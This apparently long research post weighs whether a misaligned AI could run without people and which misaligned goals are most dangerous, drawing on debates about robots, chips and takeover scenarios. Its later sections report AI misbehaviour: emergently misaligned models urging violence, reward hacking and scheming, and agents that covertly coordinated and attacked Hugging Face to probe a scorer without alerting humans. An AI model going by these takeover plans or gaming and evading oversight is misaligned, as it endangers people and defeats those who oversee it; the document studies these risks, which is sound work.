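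In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The participants' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing that held them back. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models were more accurate by 2026, so a trial with current models might produce a larger effect.

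AI can help beginners a great deal when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI did better than beginners with only the internet, and even better than experts. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. No comparable trial in a physical laboratory with 2026 models appears to have been published, so we don't know how much of this advantage would carry over to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

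A trial of beginners is also limited evidence about trained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. On the one task where they could check, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but all of their participants were near-beginners.

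For premise 1, AI's effect on experts may matter more. Suppose AI lets one expert do work that used to take five, and that 1% of the people a misaligned AI asks would help while another 1% would report it. The misaligned AI's chance of getting all the help it needs before anyone reports it then rises from 3% to 50%. But real experts may be much more likely to report the request than to help, in which case the AI would gain less.

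Skill is also only one limit on such a plan. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They predicted that, in that case, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. Such an outbreak could still fall far short of mass death, and even further short of extinction.

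## How many people an AI needs to keep running

If Cotra is right that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, a misaligned AI would need far more people for a constructive goal than for a destructive one, which might take only five. But if robots did so much of the work that 3,000 people were enough to keep the AI running, it might bribe, deceive or threaten all of them. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says that a few coerced people or willing defectors become a serious concern once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds.

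Her figure of tens of millions is a guess, and nobody seems to have made a proper count. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production, record how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems, and track how the number of people needed falls.

### What would fail first

If everyone died and the machines were left undamaged, the industries AI depends on would fail at very different speeds. The times below are rough estimates by Heninger, Lee and people arguing about the question online.

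| Layer | What people do now | How long it might last without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | Run power plants, deliver fuel, mend lines | Days to months |
| Electricity from solar panels | Install them and repair their electronics | 25 to 30 years, perhaps longer |
| Cooling and repair | Replace failed parts and look after the buildings | No estimate, but cooling stops when the power does |
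| Chips already made | Install and replace them | Five to seven years in a data centre, perhaps decades with light use |
| Chip factories | Fix machines and adjust their settings | Production soon stops, and restarting it could take decades |
| Mines and transport | Dig, load, drive and repair | Deliveries soon stop, leaving whatever is in stock |

The figures for the grid are the least reliable. One participant in an online argument expected the grid to collapse within days and generators to break within weeks or months, but he cited other forum posts rather than an engineering study. The order of failure is more certain than the timing. Plants that burn fuel should stop before solar panels do, because they depend on deliveries.

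Estimates for chips differ partly because people imagine different uses. Heninger's five to seven years is for a GPU doing AI work. Others point out that an AI with no way to replace its chips would keep them cool and free of dust, and would leave most of them switched off. Suppose that it finds 500 million usable chips and that half of the stored ones fail every 20 years. After a century it would still have

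500 million / 2^5 ≈ 16 million.

Whether that is plenty depends on how many chips one AI needs, which is also in dispute.

Making new chips requires far more. The AI systems would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into them with lithography machines, and put up new buildings and power plants for the finished chips. Lee expects that machines already do most of the routine work inside chip factories, and that people remain because somebody has to be there when a machine breaks at night, though he says he doesn't know the industry well. Neither he nor Cotra has a figure for how automated the factories are at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that the leading AI companies depend on for their chips.

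### What counts as self-sufficient

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposed its milestone because people use "artificial general intelligence" so loosely that some think we already have it. If everyone died, a self-sufficient AI population could at first keep growing by making its software more efficient and running more copies on the same chips. After that, it would need more chips and power. To keep growing, it would have to find new raw materials, cope with its own pollution, protect itself from rare events such as geomagnetic storms, and eventually make scientific discoveries that humans never made.

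A constructive goal may require less than Cotra's definition does. An AI whose goal was to keep one city lit for thirty years would have to maintain and replace its equipment, but it wouldn't have to multiply. It could stop needing people some time before it met the definition.

The definition is also demanding, with good reason, in that it depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI systems have become able to run power plants by operating robots, but people still do the work. If everyone then died, the AI systems would have the necessary skills but might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. Cotra adds that they might find a creative solution.

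She expects chip makers and AI companies to race to automate their work once AI can do it, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. These companies like new technology and don't face the rules that apply to businesses serving consumers. They would already have automated much of their work with earlier systems, and an AI company with a slow supplier could take over the supplier's work itself.

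This argument is more convincing for chip design than for a quartz mine. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate with Lee, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where the incentive to automate may be weaker. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would do those jobs. She compared them to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time because developers had trained them on a very broad range of material. If she is right, no mine would need its own special project, though someone would still have to buy the robots and send them there.

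Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether it exists, because people still do odd jobs and it isn't clear how hard those people would be to replace. If she is right, the number of people an AI needs will be hardest to judge when that number is close to zero.

### Degrees of independence

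A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three thresholds on the path to full automation. Each depends on what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it.

| Threshold | What happens if people stop work |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls, but for the first time not to zero |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AI systems stopped |
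| Supremacy | Output rises |

Farming hasn't reached even the first of these, which shows that an industry can be highly mechanised and still depend completely on people. Modern machines have multiplied harvests, but we would starve if nobody operated them, just as medieval peasants would have starved if they had stopped working.

Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and wouldn't be very surprised if it had already reached it. She expects research to pass parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn physical skills, so automating chip factories and power plants would then mainly require making enough robots and putting AI systems in enough places.

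An AI could stop gaining from sharing before it became fully independent. Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if losing its human staff would slow it by less than 25%. If AI production reached the same point, *θ* in Mohseni's model would be above 0.75. In the earlier example, the AI stopped gaining from sharing at 0.7.

### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

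His main reason is that he has watched simpler robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship delivered lunches in a wheeled box that moved at four miles an hour. It worked well, and he wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he can't think of any major technical breakthrough they needed. He suspects that engineering, maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo's driverless taxi software also works, but the company still needs years to expand.

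Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots are so much less useful than people. Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely to be their brains than their bodies. In that case, better AI would make the existing bodies useful, and companies could quickly put it into every robot they made. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, and a human hand has many touch sensors to help with that. Collier mentions an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that no sensors can yet record what a hand feels, so developers lack the data to train a robot's touch. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as driverless cars use lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

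Lee concedes that hands may matter less than they seem to, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs if reliable robots were cheap enough. He worries more about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. He compares this to flight, where aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways but we are nowhere near building a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

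They also disagree about whether automating chip factories would be profitable. Lee asks whether the factories would run much faster without people, and if not, why anyone would make a fortune by replacing them. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC can't expand quickly enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be very profitable, but he suspects the shortage is of experts whose knowledge is hard to write down, in which case replacing the people who do routine jobs would help only a little. If he's right, companies would still have the profit motive Cotra describes, but they would have to automate the hardest jobs first to benefit.

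### Thousands of workers or tens of millions

The two forecasters also disagree about how many workers with cameras and earpieces an AI economy would need. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled workers might be enough. Lee says it would take tens of millions. Cotra says she is imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing whatever the robots can't. Lee still thinks that is too few people, but says he doesn't know whether the right number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

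The difference comes partly from how completely machines can take over a job. Suppose AI now depends on 30 million people and the amount of work stays the same.

| Share of the work that machines take over | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 300,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 |

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a typical job and hire a person for the rest, because a simple robot with a human assistant is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. To reduce the number of people needed to the thousands, Cotra's figure, machines would have to take over about 99.99% of the work. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

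The work is also spread over many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be in Chile. Other people have to log forests, climb telephone poles to replace cables, and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. If the AI's supply chain has 100,000 such sites, and each needs one person on each of three daily shifts, the AI needs 300,000 people, even if each is busy for only a few minutes. The AI could reduce this number by simplifying its supply chain. It could also fly workers between sites, but a breakdown would then last until somebody arrived.

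Lee has another argument against the very low numbers. If an AI economy needed only a thousand human bodies, he says, the AI could use bad robots instead and keep repairing or replacing them. So an economy that needs only a thousand people may be hardly any easier to achieve than one that needs nobody. If he is right, we shouldn't expect a long period in which a misaligned AI depends on a small group of people who could refuse to help it.

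### How quickly robots could multiply

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that humanoid production could reach about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times current output, before running short of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement. Most other components aren't currently a constraint.

At first, the time it takes to build new factories limits how fast production can grow. A factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, though some take as little as six, and more than two years in most Western countries. Based on the most comparable products, Epoch AI suggests that output of robots with mature designs might double every 10 to 16 months, though it can't tell whether the comparison is too optimistic or too pessimistic. If humanoid production grew at these rates, starting now from 17,000 a year,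 the total number ever made would reach the following levels.

| Robots made in total | Output doubles every 10 months | Every 12 months | Every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 100 million | 11 years | 13 years | 16 years |
| 1 billion | 14 years | 16 years | 20 years |

The calculation assumes that manufacturers expand the supply of reducers well before output reaches 500,000. If output doubled every year, it would reach that level in about five years.

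Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, which is close to these figures. So he and Cotra hardly disagree about how fast production can grow, but, as Cotra says, they disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of the trend. The table also raises a problem for her forecast. If output doubles every year, factories will have made only about 17 million humanoids in ten years, fewer than the tens of millions of people she thinks AI now needs. Her forecast could still come true if growth were faster, if one robot could do the work of several people, or if specialised machines did most of the work.

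The totals also assume that robots last. The number in working order can't exceed yearly output multiplied by how many years each one works. At 500,000 a year, robots that last ten years would build up to a fleet of five million. If they lasted a week and nobody could repair them, no more than about 9,600 would ever work at once. That is why Lee pays so much attention to repair, and why production figures alone are a poor guide to how many people robots could replace.

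### Living off salvage

An AI might not need a large fleet of robots if it could start with a few and rebuild. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that almost as soon as human-level AI exists, it could, with very little preparation, kill everyone and work its way back up to running the world.

Byrnes defended this elsewhere with a thought experiment. In it, every human suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots that it operates remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and each chip they bring back can run another copy of the AI. They also build more robots out of scrap, and those robots build more. Byrnes thinks the AI systems could find hundreds of millions more chips by breaking into big data centres. They eventually need new chip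 factories, but they can take as long as they like to build them.

One critic objected that the grid would fail long before the AI could rebuild anything. When Byrnes pointed out that his AI ran on solar panels, the critic agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, "painfully and slowly". Many home solar panels switch themselves off when the grid fails, but Byrnes thinks a good electrical engineer could keep them running with car batteries and other common parts.

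Another critic doubts that robots made from scrap could build more robots for long. Each would be a little less precise than the one that made it, and the work would wear out the originals. Suppose that the first two robots each build two more before they break, and that each robot in later generations builds only 80% as many as the one that made it. The new generations would number about 4, 6, 8, 8, 7 and 5, and after a few more the robots would die out. If quality didn't decline, the tenth new generation would have 2,048 robots. The AI would therefore have to learn to make good parts before its first robots wore out. It would have a better chance if it began with a thousand factory-made robots, and companies are making more of those every year.

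Critics also say that modern chip factories are too complicated to recreate. Byrnes replies that people designed them to be cheap to run rather than easy to build. An AI could draw circuits with electron beams, which he thinks is far simpler than the leading method. Electron beams are too slow for any company to make chips in bulk this way, but the AI could make up for this by filling enormous warehouses with the machines. Another participant, who imagined having 10,000 robots, still thought it would be hard to survive for more than a few years and eventually make new GPUs.

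How many people an AI needs may depend most on how much computing power it uses. Byrnes expects human-level AI to run on about one gaming GPU, because he thinks it will work more like a human brain than like today's language models. Nobody has built this kind of AI, and he guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away. If it instead takes 10,000 high-quality GPUs to control one robot, the 16 million chips left after a century in the earlier example could control only about 1,600 robots.

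If he is right about this, deployment would hardly matter, and the number of people an AI needs could fall from tens of millions to zero before companies had automated their mines and factories. An AI with a constructive goal would then have little reason to wait for that automation.

### A century, according to language models

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a much slower timeline. Hiroshi Yamakawa, of the University of Tokyo, listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, such as self-repair, a lasting energy supply and self-replication, with ChatGPT's help. He then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each one for AI with hands-on human help, with remote help, and with no help on Earth or in space.

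In four of the five sets of ratings, the task gets harder as people help less. With full human support, AI might acquire the technologies within several decades. Without any human help on Earth, two of those four sets suggested that many of the technologies would take a century or more. The other two suggested several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. Yamakawa concludes that AI would probably need more than 100 years to become independent without human help.

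The fifth set of ratings, from a second run of Gemini in a similar setting, reversed the pattern by rating AI's task easiest in space with no people around. Yamakawa suggests reasons this might be true, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of regulation. But the same model gave opposite answers on two occasions, which is a reason to distrust both. He warns readers not to trust the predictions too much, but adds that human forecasts often lack clear reasoning too.

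Yamakawa's list also includes the ability to make ethical judgements by human standards, which the models rated as extremely hard without human help. An AI that had killed everyone wouldn't need that ability. His scenario also assumes no human help, whereas Cotra expects people to spend the coming years building most of what the AI will need. Yamakawa says human assistance could shorten the wait significantly, so his result isn't strong evidence against her forecast.

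### What would show either forecaster wrong

Some of the evidence should arrive within two or three years. Cotra would expect self-sufficient AI later if general-purpose robots stopped improving, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work in chip factories and power plants. She would also like graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. Lee would expect it earlier if humanoids became cheap, numerous and easy to repair sooner than he predicts, even if their hands were still poor.

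Epoch AI's figures suggest a rough test. If annual output doubles every year from 17,000 robots, it will reach about 136,000 in three years. Output well below that would count against Cotra's forecast, at least for the route that relies on humanoids. Much higher output would count against Lee only if the robots did useful jobs and worked for months between repairs, since companies can also sell robots to laboratories or use them for display.

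Cotra and Lee would interpret it differently if specialised robots spread quickly through factories while humanoids remained rare. Cotra would see automation taking over more of the supply chain. Lee would see confirmation that companies prefer a cheap machine with a person beside it, and he would expect people to remain essential. The count Cotra wants of the people needed could settle this. If the number fell from 30 million to 300,000 and then stayed there, Lee would look right, whereas a steady fall towards a few thousand would favour Cotra.

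The forecasts will take longer to test. Cotra says only that AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient by 2036, so if people are still indispensable then, that will be moderate evidence against the forecast. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of appearing before the mid-2040s, and its arrival by then would be strong evidence that Lee was wrong.

We might get much less warning if AI became independent of people without using ordinary robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems might develop microscopic machines that copy themselves, and that we can't put the chance of this very low. Lee agrees that a sufficiently clever AI would probably find some way to manage without people, but thinks the new technology could plausibly take decades to develop.

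## Which misaligned goals come out as most dangerous

AI may be able to do without people in about ten years if Cotra is right, or in fifty if Lee is. Both forecasts are about when an AI could achieve a constructive goal. They don't address how many AI systems will have such a goal, or whether those systems would kill people to achieve it.

The danger of mass killing from any type of goal is a product of three chances:

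danger = (chance that a misaligned AI has the goal) × (chance that it could succeed) × (chance that it would choose mass killing).

Success here means killing a great many people, if the AI tries to. The argument about human cooperation mostly concerns this second factor, and Heninger's point about dependence affects the third, but neither affects the first. A goal that is easy to achieve does no harm if no AI has it, and a very common goal does little harm if killing people wouldn't serve it.

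### Four types of goal

| Type of goal | How long the AI needs people | Its reason to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction as an end in itself | Until the destruction is complete | Killing is the goal, or part of it |
| Open-ended use of resources | Until machines can replace them | Weak at first, much stronger once people are only in the way |
| Short-term goals, with no interest in what follows | Until the task or deadline is over | Only if killing helps before then |
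| Limited goals that a little would satisfy | As long as the AI wants to keep what it has | Weak, because it can get what it wants without a fight |

An AI that wants the highest score by Friday loses nothing if the power fails on Saturday, so its need for people doesn't restrain it in the way Heninger describes. But mass killing would take longer than the AI has and would rarely raise its score. The main worry about short-term goals is careless harm, as in the comparison with a nuclear meltdown.

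An AI with a limited goal has little to gain from violence and a lot to lose. The standard objection is Bostrom's example of an AI that never stops checking that it has ten paperclips, but this objection is strongest if the AI can take over the world at almost no risk. If the attempt might fail, and the AI would then lose the paperclips it already has, leaving people alone is the safer way to keep them.

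### An example with invented numbers

The figures below are invented, only to show how the three factors interact. Suppose that 1% of misaligned AIs want to destroy humanity and 30% want endless resources. Suppose also that either kind has a 5% chance of being able to kill a great many people before AI is self-sufficient, and a 60% chance afterwards.

| Period and goal | Has the goal | Could succeed | Would choose mass killing | Danger |
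|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-sufficiency, destructive | 1% | 5% | 90% | 0.045% |
| Before self-sufficiency, resources | 30% | 5% | 2% | 0.03% |
| After self-sufficiency, destructive | 1% | 60% | 90% | 0.54% |
| After self-sufficiency, resources | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9% |

The destructive goal is one and a half times as dangerous as the resource goal in the first period, but the resource goal is about 17 times as dangerous as the destructive one in the second. This is because an AI that wants resources no longer needs people by then, so its chance of choosing to kill them rises from 2% to 50%. The 50% is only a guess, though Greenblatt also expects an AI takeover to kill about half of everyone alive.

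If AIs with either goal are equally able to kill, the danger from each goal depends only on how common it is and how likely an AI with that goal is to choose killing. In the first period, an AI with the destructive goal is 45 times as likely to choose killing as one with the resource goal (90% against 2%), so the destructive goal is more dangerous if it is more than 1/45 as common. If 30% of misaligned AIs want resources, more than about 0.67% would need to have the destructive goal. In the second period, it would need to be more than 5/9 as common as the resource goal, which is about 17% of misaligned AIs.

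The lead in the first period could easily disappear. If the resource-seeking AI chose mass killing 3% of the time instead of 2%, the two goals would be equally dangerous. That increase is easy to imagine, because an AI that expects people to shut it down soon has less reason for restraint.

A very common goal can also be dangerous even if it rarely leads to killing. Suppose 60% of misaligned AIs have short-term goals, and those that attempt mass killing have the same 5% chance of success. They would match the destructive goal's 0.045% if only 1.5% of them made the attempt. Even 1.5% may be far too high for AIs that want a good score on their current task.

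The calculation leaves out permanent disempowerment. An AI that took permanent control of humanity without killing anyone would add nothing to these totals, although many people would consider that outcome almost as bad. By their standard, the figures for the resource goal are too low.

### If destruction is easier

Premise 3 implies that the destructive goal should have a higher chance of success in the first period. It isn't obvious why, if both AIs are trying to kill the same people, since they would need the same helpers and the same people might report them. The resource-seeking AI needs its workers alive, but that is already why it so rarely chooses to kill, so lowering its chance of success for the same reason would count that restraint twice.

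The destructive AI does have the advantage that it can also use plans that would destroy it, such as those that bring down the power grid along with everything else. Some of these extra plans may need fewer helpers. The table shows what happens if we raise only its chance of success in the first period.

| Destructive AI's chance of success | Danger from the destructive goal | How common the goal must be, compared with the resource goal, to lead |
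|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.045% | More than 1/45 |
| 10% | 0.09% | More than 1/90 |
| 20% | 0.18% | More than 1/180 |
| 50% | 0.45% | More than 1/450 |

So if the asymmetry is large, even a very rare destructive goal can be the main danger in the first period. The asymmetry matters much less in the second period. Even if the destructive AI were certain to succeed then, the danger from its goal would be 1% × 100% × 90%, or 0.9%, a tenth of the danger from the resource goal.

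The 9% assumes that people fail to find and correct the resource-seeking AIs during the first period. To make the two goals equally dangerous afterwards, people would have to catch 94% of the resource-seeking AIs and none of the destructive ones. That would be difficult, but they might have decades to do it.

Which goals are most dangerous then depends on how common each one is. Nobody has measured that, but there is evidence on three ways an AI could acquire a destructive goal: through a mistake in training, as a side effect of training on something else, or because a person wanted it to have one.

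### A plus sign that became a minus sign

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2019 while training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever people rated worst. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty linked to how far the text strayed from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently.

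OpenAI had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, but the model soon produced only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

The episode shows that a description of what people most want to avoid can become a target by accident. An AI that has learned to rate mass death as the worst possible outcome would rate it as the best if someone reversed the sign of its reward. But GPT-2 only produced text and had no plans for the world, and anyone who read a single sample could see the failure. To be dangerous, a model with a reversed reward would have to hide what it had learned, even though its training had rewarded it for being as offensive as possible.

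### Models that learn to sound hostile

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

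The rate of misaligned answers after training varies widely. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), six training runs on insecure code produced models that gave misaligned answers between 1.75% and 5.25% of the time, while the model before this training gave none. These rates are low enough that their uncertainty ranges reach zero or nearly zero.

Domingues and colleagues measured hostility to humans separately from other kinds of bad behaviour. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of examples and recorded how much the rate of anti-human answers rose, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means every answer became hostile.

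| Model | Average rise in anti-human answers |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 |

A rise of 0.46 would mean that a model that had never voiced hostility before now did so in 46% of its coherent answers. The questions invited this sort of behaviour, but models fine-tuned on harmless answers to the same training prompts hardly changed, so the questions alone don't explain the rise. The two newest models changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, may have changed less because the training method reached only part of it.

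OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law and car maintenance, and also with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. Looking for the cause inside the models, they found a pattern of internal activity that became stronger in every misaligned model they examined, which they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some models that reason in writing before they answer also produced text about having a "bad boy" persona.

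These characters probably come from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that matched similar patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Destructive goals may be more common than if AIs acquired goals at random. Few of the countless goals an AI could have would be fully achieved once everyone was dead. But stories contain plenty of villains who want to destroy the world, and a model that slips into playing one could adopt the villain's aims.

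It is less clear that ordinary training would have this effect. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no broad misalignment. Researchers at AISI report some misalignment from cheating in experimental training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The effect can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues eliminated it from a model trained on insecure code with further training on about 200 harmless examples.

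### Voicing hostility and having a goal

None of these rates is an estimate of the first factor. If a model calls for human extinction in 5% of its answers, that doesn't mean there is a 5% chance it wants extinction, because a model can express a goal it doesn't have, as an actor does when playing a role.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, separates several claims that people often conflate, including that an AI has goals people would reject, that it tends to pursue them on its own initiative, and that it knows people would object and hides what it is doing. A destructive goal could lead to mass killing only if at least the first two were true, and a plan that took months would probably require the third. Experiments on emergent misalignment mostly test whether a model says harmful things in answer to questions.

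In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether such models have a consistent character. They fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad examples, asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled.

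| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | Never |
| Bad security advice | 97% | Never |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | Never |

The last three were probably not lying about themselves, because they gave harmful answers to nearly every question, which a model hiding a harmful goal would presumably avoid. The version trained on insecure code usually failed to recognise its own very harmful answers. Given a choice between one of its answers and a substitute, it picked its own 97% of the time if the answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was very harmful. All six versions gave harmful answers less consistently than the table suggests, since asking each question only once produced fewer of them.

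There is some evidence on the other side. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models and found that those which chose harmful intentions in a questionnaire also tended to behave more harmfully, with a correlation of 0.90. Models trained on false trivia scored 0.92 for harmful intentions, and those trained on bad code scored 0.19. When asked about their goals, some of these models expressed hostility to humans and a desire for power. So a model's stated intentions can help predict how it answers other questions, but neither the stated intentions nor the answers show whether it would work towards human extinction for a year without being asked.

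Tests in which AI systems act are more relevant than tests in which they only answer questions. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests how often AI agents take harmful actions, Grok 4.20 did so 36% of the time on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did. The rates fell close to zero when the agents faced no threat and had no opportunity to do harm, and *AM-Bench* concludes that the behaviour doesn't arise spontaneously. This is consistent with AI systems doing harm as a means to something else. But it is weak evidence against destructive goals, because an AI that wanted destruction for its own sake would also do nothing without an opportunity. A more revealing test would give agents an opportunity to do harm but no threat to respond to.

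### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents had an opportunity to do serious damage. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which the agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Many were given impossible tasks by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, which OpenAI hadn't intended, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

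METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. The agents soon found a way to calculate the hidden codes, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how that scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

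METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
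| Resetting the software they were meant to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR's staff didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

Damage for its own sake isn't among these reasons. One agent realised that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and decided against it on ethical grounds, though it continued with the attack. Another rejected a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering. But such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

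The incident mostly fits the third type of goal, a short-term aim that doesn't depend on what happens afterward. But some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result, and several handed their research to a successor before their time ran out. These agents were pursuing something beyond their own scores, even if only other agents' scores. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

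### Motives that look the same in training

The behavioral selection model, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, helps explain why agents might care so much about a scorer. In this model, training strengthens whatever motives lead to rewarded behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* distinguishes three kinds of AI that could result. A fitness-seeker wants to score well, or to be the kind of AI that developers keep using. A schemer behaves well in training to gain power later for some long-term goal. A kludge has a patchwork of habits that happened to earn rewards, such as flattering the user.

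Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that the misalignment of current systems is still somewhat incoherent but looks increasingly like fitness-seeking. It describes fitness-seekers as safer than schemers in many ways, but also explains how they could disempower humanity. If the paper is right about current systems, short-term goals are now the most common type of misaligned goal.

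Schemers are harder to assess, because all three kinds of AI can behave equally well in training. A schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything, so we can't tell from good behaviour in training whether it is destructive or constructive. Suppose that one schemer in a hundred wants destruction and the other 99 want resources. With equal ability, the destructive goal is too rare to be the more dangerous one even before self-sufficiency, because the ratio of 1/99 is below the threshold of 1/45. If destruction is four times as easy, the threshold falls to 1/180 and the destructive goal is clearly more dangerous. We can't tell from any experiment so far whether the real ratio is above or below such a threshold.

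### People who would choose the goal themselves

A person could deliberately give an AI the goal of causing extinction, which is one of RAND's four requirements. An AI that obeys such a person isn't misaligned under the definition used here, because its user intends what it does, but the three factors still apply.

Bostrom's near certainty that somebody wants to destroy the world doesn't carry over to the copies of one AI model, but it does carry over to the people who use them. Suppose that 100 million people use a capable AI, that one in a million of them would like to destroy humanity, and that each of these 100 people asks for its help ten times. If the AI agrees to one such request in a thousand, the chance that it agrees at least once is

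1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

This assumes the AI decides on each request independently. An AI that refused firmly for the same reason every time would do much better, while one with a weakness that one person found and published might do much worse.

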